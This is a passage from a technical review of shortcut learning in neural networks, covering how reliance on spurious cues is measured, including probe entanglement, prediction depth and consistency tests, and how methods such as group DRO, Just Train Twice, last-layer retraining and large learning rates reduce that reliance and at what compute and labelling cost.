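Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, looks at the directions in which a network represents the label and the shortcut. At each layer, one simple linear classifier, called a probe, learns to predict the label, and another learns to predict the shortcut. If c and s are their lists of weights, then

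entanglement = |c · s| / (length of c × length of s)

Entanglement is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they are the same or opposite. Singh fine-tuned two language models with 1 billion parameters on film-review sentences. In one experiment, the shortcut was letter case, with negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training examples followed this pattern, Llama 3.2's accuracy on unaltered sentences was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% without the shortcut, and entanglement in the deeper layers was high. In another experiment, the shortcut was a speaker label at the start of each sentence. Probes could read this label almost perfectly, but entanglement was lower and accuracy fell less. A probe's success at reading a cue therefore does not show that the network relies on it.

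Low entanglement does not prove that a network ignores a shortcut, because the network can combine evidence from two directions at right angles. In Singh's larger runs, entanglement for the speaker label ended below 0.01, but Llama still scored 14 points higher with the labels than without them. That is close to the 15-point gap for the word-reuse shortcut on MNLI.

### Early signs during training

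Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, asked which spurious features become shortcuts. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers an example passes through before the network's answer stops changing. To find the answer at each layer, they classified the example by the labels of the 29 training examples whose representations at that layer were most similar to its own.

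One experiment used images that each paired two features of different depths, one of them spurious. Both features always matched the label in training, but in the test images the half containing the spurious feature was blanked out.

| Spurious feature | Core feature | Accuracy with the core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
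| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| White patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

The networks ignored the spurious feature when it was harder than the core feature and relied on it when it was clearly easier. The patch and the digits had similar depths, and the result varied by about 20 points between runs because different random starts led the networks to different features.

Prediction depth can also give an early warning. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. After one pass over the data, its answers for many images already settled in the first few layers, and the number of such images stayed about the same throughout training. Attribution maps for those layers highlighted chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. The network's AUC was 0.94 when the patients with collapsed lungs had drains and 0.74 when they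 did not, a difference that was not visible in the accuracy curve during training.

An early answer is suspicious here because the diagnosis is hard even for radiologists. Early answers are expected when the core feature is easy.

### Testing whether compute is the cause

To find out whether a shortage of compute explains a shortcut, researchers need to vary one resource at a time:

- **Steps.** Train the same network for longer on the same examples, and save copies along the way.
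- **Distinct data.** Add new examples from the same source, and keep the number of steps the same.
- **Width.** Use a wider network with the same examples and number of steps.

The learning rate has to be accounted for in all three cases. Many training schedules lower it gradually until the end of the run, so a longer run also spends more time at high learning rates. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* found that high rates by themselves reduce reliance on shortcuts, so they could explain some of the improvement seen in a longer run.

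Another useful control is to train the network with the shortcut shuffled across the training examples, so that it no longer predicts the label. If the network still cannot learn the core feature, the compute budget is too small to learn it, even without the shortcut. If it can, competition from the shortcut is more likely to have caused the original failure.

At each training compute setting, researchers can shuffle the values of one feature at a time across new examples and plot how much accuracy falls. Plotting the core feature and the shortcut separately matters because a network can learn to use one while still relying on the other.

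| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| With more steps, core reliance rises and shortcut reliance falls | The network was short of steps |
| With more steps, core reliance rises and shortcut reliance stays the same | More steps add the core feature but leave the shortcut in place |
| With more steps, neither changes, and the network fits every minority training example | It has probably memorised them, so more distinct data is the next thing to try |
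| With more steps, neither changes, and minority training errors remain | The network may be on a plateau, or too small |
| More distinct data helps at the same number of steps | The network was short of data |
| Only more width helps | The network was too small |
| Nothing helps, but the control run learns the core feature | The data or the loss may favour the shortcut at any budget |

A plateau is hard to rule out, but tracking the weights, as Barak and colleagues did for networks learning parities, or retraining the last layer at intervals may reveal progress that is not visible in the accuracy curve.

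Each compute setting needs several runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on the HANS sentences with subject and object swapped it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Someone who compared one short run with one long run could easily mistake this variation for an effect of training time.

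Repeating only the fine-tuning understates how much models vary between training runs. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), pairs of models from the same pretraining run gave the same answer on 88.3% of the HANS examples that contradict the shortcut, compared with 81.9% for pairs from different pretraining runs.

Detecting an effect can require many runs. If results vary by 20 points between runs, as in Murali and colleagues' hardest case, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of 20 × √(2/n) points. A 10-point effect then takes 32 runs per setting to detect at two standard errors.

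### Consistency across close variants

Current models still give different answers to nearly identical questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when a model had to get all 16 attempts at a family right, four per variant. On this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

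A model that relies on a shortcut should make errors where a particular cue points to the wrong answer, so inconsistent answers alone do not prove a shortcut. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, which may be random slips. In 73% of wrong answers, the model had misread an image, for example by miscounting objects.

Another 8% of the wrong answers look more like shortcuts, because the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, such as an altered condition in a well-known riddle. An AI model assigned these causes to a sample of the wrong answers, so the shares are approximate. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates do not describe everyday use.

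Using more computation to reason through each answer raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

Consistency does not rule out a shortcut either. If all four variants contain the same cue, a model that follows it will be consistently wrong when the cue is misleading and will get a perfect score when the cue happens to be right.

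### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Most of these tests require researchers to suspect a particular cue before they can shuffle it, insert it or train a probe for it. A model can therefore pass every test for known cues while relying on another one. Testing on data from a new source, as Zech and colleagues did with a third hospital system, can reveal a problem without identifying the cue, but accuracy may also fall for other reasons.

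Some methods search for possible shortcuts. Prediction depth can flag suspiciously easy answers. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines attribution maps by meaningful image region across many images, and reports finding shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of the images. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches each image for a small set of regions whose removal changes the network's answer to a chosen wrong one. With all these methods, a person still has to recognise the result as a shortcut, which is difficult when the cue is a faint blur or a trace of image compression.

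Researchers can also check whether the cues they know about explain all of a network's accuracy. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiments on faces, ethnicity, gender and age did not fully explain it, so the networks were probably using at least one other feature. The test could not identify what else they were using.

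## How shortcuts are reduced and what each method costs

Most methods for reducing a known shortcut treat training examples differently depending on whether the shortcut gives the right answer for them. They rely on group labels, which record both the class and the shortcut's value, such as "waterbird on land". Some need a group label for every training example, some need them for only a small set, and some try to guess them. Other methods change the training settings instead.

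### Balancing the groups

One option is to change how much each group counts in training. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Balanced sampling keeps all the examples but draws from each group equally often. Reweighting scales the losses so that each group counts equally. All three lower the shortcut's effective rate of agreement with the label to 50%, so the shortcut alone no longer helps to predict the label.

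Subsampling saves compute but discards data. On Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, it keeps only 224 of 4,795. Balanced sampling keeps every image but repeats the rare ones. With 32 images from each group in a batch of 128, each image of a waterbird on land appears about 22 times in the 38 steps that an ordinary pass takes. This repetition makes the rare images easier to memorise, which is why wide networks trained on reweighted CelebA did badly on the minority.

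Shortcuts can also help learning, although balancing is based on the assumption that they only do harm. Chou and Hoang's two-layer transformers learned the sum more often when the shortcut was stronger. On graphs, Ye and colleagues got better results by removing examples too deep for the network, a method that doesn't involve making group sizes equal.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group does worst. The objective comes from earlier work, and Sagawa and colleagues studied how to make it work in large neural networks. Training looks for the parameters that minimise

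largest value, over all groups, of the group's average loss

The training procedure keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw examples from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(rate × loss), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the examples, with the step size multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.05 and 3.00, the values for the classifier that looks only at the background. After 100 updates each at a rate of 0.01, the second group has about 19 times the weight of the first, or 95% of the total. In real training, the second group's loss would fall as the network learned to fit that group, and the weights would settle.

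Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but it adds less than 5% to the running time. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and balanced sampling in 2019, tuning weight decay and training length for each. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
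| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Balanced sampling did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, apparently because it gave the rarest group too much weight. Group DRO, by contrast, can lower a group's weight once its loss is low.

Group DRO fails when the network can fit every training example, because the worst group's training loss is then close to zero and the objective has little left to reduce. With default settings and training to convergence, both group DRO and ordinary training scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group. Much stronger weight decay raised group DRO's score to 86.7%, and stopping early raised it to 88.3%. The same changes lowered ordinary training's score to 37.8% and 25.0%, respectively.

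Models still generalise less well on small groups than on large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. If C is 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.06 for a group of 1,000. On Waterbirds with strong weight decay, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

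In the early-stopping results, the number of steps needed also depended on the loss. A single pass over Waterbirds, or 38 steps, was nearly enough for group DRO, which had a worst-group accuracy of 86.0%. Ordinary training had only 6.7% after the same number of steps, with the same pretrained network and images.

### Training twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) is meant to find minority-group examples without group labels. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes it as training an ordinary network, repeating the examples that network got wrong, and training again on the enlarged set. The first run has to stop early, while the network still makes errors. After 300 passes over Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 made no training errors, so JTT would have had no examples to repeat.

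JTT works if the network learns the shortcut well before the core feature, because the early errors are then mostly minority examples. Yang and Dziugaite (2023) proved that a simplified network's early outputs separate examples by their spurious feature, and used this result to build a related method called Spare. In a 2025 comparison in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 83.8% on Waterbirds, 81.5% on CelebA and 67.3% on Colored MNIST.

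Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when the two features are not so far apart. They compared the set of examples that each method flagged with the true minority, using the Jaccard score:

Jaccard score = examples in both sets / examples in either set

When both features were parities, the network learned the shortcut in an early burst, and JTT and Spare identified the minority well. When both were staircases, the network learned them together, and the Jaccard score stayed below 0.5, as it did on a harder version of the two-part images. Repeating the flagged examples did not improve worst-group accuracy in these cases.

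In a set of 10,000 examples with an agreement rate of 90%, a first network that always follows the shortcut gets exactly the 1,000 minority examples wrong, and including each of them nine times balances the groups. If the first network has instead learned a little of both features and gets 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority right, it makes 900 errors on the majority and only 400 on the minority, for a Jaccard score of 0.21. Including each error nine times then lowers the agreement rate only to 79%.

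Qiu and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks pair a core feature that is hard to learn with a much simpler shortcut, which suits JTT. They also note that almost all methods of this kind need a balanced validation set for tuning, so JTT needs fewer group labels but still needs some.

### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, described earlier as a test for whether a network represents the core feature, is also a remedy for shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues call it deep feature reweighting (DFR). It trains a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, and only that set needs group labels. For a ResNet-50 with two classes, DFR trains about 4,000 of the network's more than 23 million weights.

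Retraining the last layer works when the earlier layers already represent both features. Qiu and colleagues found that mostly separate units carry the core feature and the shortcut. Retraining sharply reduced the last layer's weights on the shortcut units relative to those on the core units. Their formula for the loss predicts this, because the best response to the shortcut is zero at an agreement rate of 50%, however strong the core response is, but stays well above zero at 95%.

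The gains from retraining were largest early in training, when the network still responded weakly to the core feature. Retraining can therefore make up for some missing training steps if the earlier layers have begun to represent that feature. It helped even when Qiu and colleagues reused the original unbalanced data, with a strong penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.

Retraining reduces reliance on shortcuts but may not end it. *UNMASK* (2026) removed shortcut features from held-out texts and measured how much BERT's predicted probabilities changed. Retraining cut that change by 62% on average. No single method was best on both tasks. The paper suggests that a new last layer is too limited for natural language inference, where the shortcuts are syntactic patterns spread across all three classes.

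### When the minority has eight images

Most published results come from datasets with more minority examples than a small medical study would have. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cut four image datasets to 800 training images each, with eight in each minority group. They then tried to correct networks that had already learned the shortcut. In the versions below, the shortcut's agreement rate is 98%, except in Follicles, a medical dataset that they left unchanged and whose smallest group has 93 training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

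| Dataset | Shortcut | Before | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, smiling | Watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Camelyon17 | Colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Follicles | Follicle size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

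Last-layer retraining did poorly with 32 balanced images and well with the 372 available on Follicles. Delzer and Bender took these images from the training set to keep the comparison fair. This probably hurt the method, which works better when the last layer is retrained on images the network has not seen.

The last column is counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which creates new minority examples. An image generator edits a training image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the image's true class changed too. If it did not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. CFKD can work even when the agreement rate is 100% and the other methods have no minority examples to use. But it required the most computation, and its teacher here was a network trained on balanced data, a source of information the other methods lacked.

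Choosing settings was hard for every method that relied on groups, because each minority group had only two validation images and its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right half the time on a group has a one-in-four chance of scoring 100%. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering attribution maps. This worked well for background brightness, gave no usable labels for gender, and in the worst case labelled only 20% of a minority group correctly.

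### Large learning rates

Raising the learning rate can reduce reliance on shortcuts without group labels. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained several kinds of network at different learning rates, usually until the networks classified every training example correctly, so the low-rate runs were not simply unfinished. Higher rates gave better accuracy on test data where the shortcut was uninformative, in tasks that included parities, coloured digits and images combining a digit with a photograph. They also improved worst-group accuracy for pretrained transformers on CelebA and Waterbirds.

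In the proposed mechanism, once the network has learned the shortcut, large steps make its weights and outputs grow quickly. The network becomes very confident in the wrong answer on minority examples, and cross-entropy loss penalises this heavily. The table shows the effect for a network that follows only a shortcut with a 97.5% agreement rate, the same rate as in the coloured digits. The output strength is the score in favour of the label that the shortcut indicates.

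| Output strength | Minority's share of the loss | Minority's share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 62% | 34% |
| 6 | 98% | 91% |

With small steps, the shortcut's strength would settle at about 3.7, where the two groups' pulls on it cancel. A large step can overshoot that point, and the next minority example then produces an update big enough to disrupt the shortcut units. Consistent with this account, the networks that did best on unbiased tests were those in which minority examples had made up the largest share of a batch's loss at some point in training.

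Raising the learning rate requires no labels and no extra arithmetic per step. In one comparison with a ResNet-18, it did as well as or better than changing the batch size, momentum, weight penalties or the loss function. But training becomes unstable beyond some rate, and Barsbey and colleagues excluded rates at which test accuracy collapsed. They don't fully explain the effect or establish how several shortcuts in the same data would interact. The mechanism also depends on minority examples, so it can't help when the agreement rate is 100%.

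### Small batches

Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, offer a different explanation, in which the benefit comes from differences between batches. Gradient descent with steps of finite size behaves roughly as if it were minimising a slightly different loss:

ordinary loss + (learning rate / 4) × average squared length of the batch gradients

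That average equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the gradient from batch to batch. Training therefore favours solutions where the gradient is similar across batches. A network that relies on a shortcut gets opposite gradients from majority and minority examples, so its gradient on each batch depends on how many minority examples the batch contains. If 5% of examples are in the minority, the minority share of a batch has a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points in batches of 8 and 1.9 points in batches of 128, which makes the variance 16 times larger with the smaller batches.

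Mirzaie and colleagues prove that this penalty reduces a linear classifier's weight on the shortcut. They find that full-batch training, which has no variance between batches, gives no such benefit and can increase reliance on the shortcut. This favours their explanation over one based on step size alone, although overshooting may still matter at learning rates too high for their approximation.

Paper Notes' *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, an online summary of the work, lists the best worst-group accuracy over six learning rates for each batch size:

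| Batch size | Waterbirds | Digits and photographs | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.7% | 59.3% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 77.7% | 56.3% | 51.9% |
| 32 | 73.2% | 49.4% | 45.3% |
| 128 | 70.4% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| 256 | 68.2% | 43.4% | 45.0% |

On MultiNLI, the results varied by less than two points. Smaller batches also mean more training steps per pass over the data. On Waterbirds, one pass takes 600 steps with batches of 8 and 38 with batches of 128. If the runs had equal numbers of passes, some of the gain may have come from the extra steps. Each pass requires the same amount of arithmetic, but small batches make poorer use of parallel hardware, so training takes longer.

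*The Silent Helper* likewise finds that higher learning rates and smaller batches raise worst-group accuracy, and that the gain is larger than improved overall accuracy would explain. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) illustrates the effect more simply with huskies in snow. A batch without them doesn't strengthen the link between dogs and snow, and large steps on such batches can undo it. This explanation fits a rare coincidence better than a shortcut that appears in nearly every batch.

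The effect of small batches may disappear when the training data is fresh. *Beyond Implicit Bias* finds that in online training on images and text, small batches do not lead networks to different solutions, and their only benefit is that each step takes less compute. The study did not focus on shortcuts, but its results give reason to doubt that small batches would help a large language model that sees most of its data once.

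### Supplying the shortcut

Another approach gives the network the shortcut through a separate path, so the part being trained doesn't need to learn it. *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts* (Goyal, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies this to image generators. An adapter is a small trainable module attached to a large model whose weights stay fixed. The paper's adapter takes a photograph of a person and should pass on only the person's identity. But the training objective is to reproduce the photograph, so the adapter also learns to copy the pose and expression. Given a photograph of someone smiling, the generator then draws a smile even when the prompt specifies a snarl.

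Goyal and colleagues extracted the pose and expression from each training photograph and fed them to the generator through ControlNet, an existing module that they also kept fixed. The training objective became

minimise the difference between the photograph and generator(adapter output, pose and expression)

After training, the researchers removed ControlNet and let the prompt control the pose again. The average error in head angle fell from 16.1 to 12.7 degrees. Expressions also became closer to those the generator would have drawn without an adapter, with similarity rising from 0.35 to 0.58. Identity scores barely changed. In a second version, they first trained a LoRA module on the dataset's general style, then kept it fixed while training the adapter. This reduced the angle error to 13.3 degrees but lowered one of the two identity scores from 0.72 to 0.67.

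The method needs no minority examples, but someone has to identify the shortcut and have a module that can capture it. Running the module adds compute to every training step, but not to generation afterwards. Goyal and colleagues tested one fairly simple adapter design, which they trained for 250,000 steps on eight GPUs.

The same method could be slow in a classifier. If a fixed branch supplied the background information on Waterbirds, little loss would remain on the majority images. The rest of the network would then start learning about birds at 19% of its normal speed, according to Qiu and colleagues' formula.

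### Diverse features and edited models

Yunis got networks to use photographs as well as digits by blocking the directions that earlier networks had relied on. Later in the thesis, Yunis tested whether similar methods produce better features in general. Combining the features of several ordinary networks, trained from different random starts, worked much better on images from a new distribution than using one large network. Training the networks to differ in which examples they treat as similar brought a substantial further gain, but blocking directions brought none.

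That advantage did not carry over to language models. None of the methods Yunis tried, including penalties on similar predictions and extra weight on difficult words, clearly beat an ordinary ensemble. Diverse training needs no group labels, but each additional network requires another training run, and the method does not identify the core feature. If digits and photographs both always predict the label, someone still has to supply data or a judgement about which one to use.

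Editing a model after fine-tuning takes far fewer resources because it needs no retraining, data or group labels. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and separates the resulting changes into directions, ordered by strength. Deleting the weakest directions reduced reliance on shortcuts in three language models and largely preserved accuracy on the task. The method fails when the model learned only the shortcut during fine-tuning, because the strong directions then carry the shortcut too. Mateos Salles's models, fine-tuned on reviews whose dates always revealed the class, may be such a case.

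Removing one shortcut can also leave another in place. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested corrections to a fixed CLIP model on pictures of cars, where both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts. Without correction, accuracy on the worst combination of car, background and object was 0%. Three earlier methods left it between 0% and 6.5%, two others reached about 60%, and the paper's method reached 81.2%.

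### Comparisons with equal tuning

A new method can look better than it is if its developers tune it more carefully than they tune ordinary training. In Puli and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, the results of ordinary training varied widely with tuning.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared methods for reducing accuracy gaps between demographic groups on seven datasets, with five runs each. Well-tuned ordinary training matched the specialised methods and sometimes beat them, and no method was best everywhere. Randomly changing the training images, a standard technique that is not specific to fairness, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets. However, the study selected the ordinary models by a different rule from the rest, so the comparison was not fully equal.

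*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tuned every method by random search and selected models by worst-group accuracy. Its own method came first on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. This selection rule gives every method access to group labels, even methods meant to work without them.

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work as Intended?* finds that regularization penalties sometimes suppress core features along with spurious ones. Margin control also adds only a term to the loss, and its penalty must be well chosen to avoid the same problem.

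### Compute and labels

The table estimates the training compute each method uses on Waterbirds, as a percentage of an ordinary run of 300 passes. The JTT estimate assumes a first run of 30 passes and a second run with as many steps as the ordinary run.

| Method | Group labels needed for training | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling to 56 images per group | All images | 5% |
| Balanced sampling | All images | 100% |
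| Group DRO | All images | 100% to 105% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 110% |
| Last-layer retraining on 224 images | 224 images | 100.005% |
| Large learning rate or small batches | None | 100% |
| Five diverse networks | None | 500% |

Tuning can affect total compute more than any of these differences, since trying 20 settings takes 20 runs. Last-layer retraining takes less compute to tune because each new setting requires refitting only the last layer. For the other methods, a few dozen more minority images for validation may help more than extra compute.

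None of the single-network methods adds capacity to a network that is too narrow. But Huang and colleagues' utility rule implies that giving the minority more weight could lead a narrow network to keep the core feature and drop a less useful one.

| Scarce resource | Methods that address it | Main condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Group DRO with early stopping; last-layer retraining | The network already represents the core feature, for example from pretraining |
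| Width | A wider network; balanced sampling or group DRO if the width is fixed | The wider network does not memorise the minority, or the narrow one can spare the capacity |
| Distinct data | Strong weight decay with group DRO; large learning rates and small batches | The training set contains some minority examples |
| Minority examples | CFKD; supplying the shortcut | A reliable teacher, or a module that carries the shortcut |
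| Group labels | Just Train Twice; large learning rates and small batches; trimming the fine-tuning update | For Just Train Twice, the network learns the shortcut well before the core feature; for trimming, fine-tuning also taught the task |
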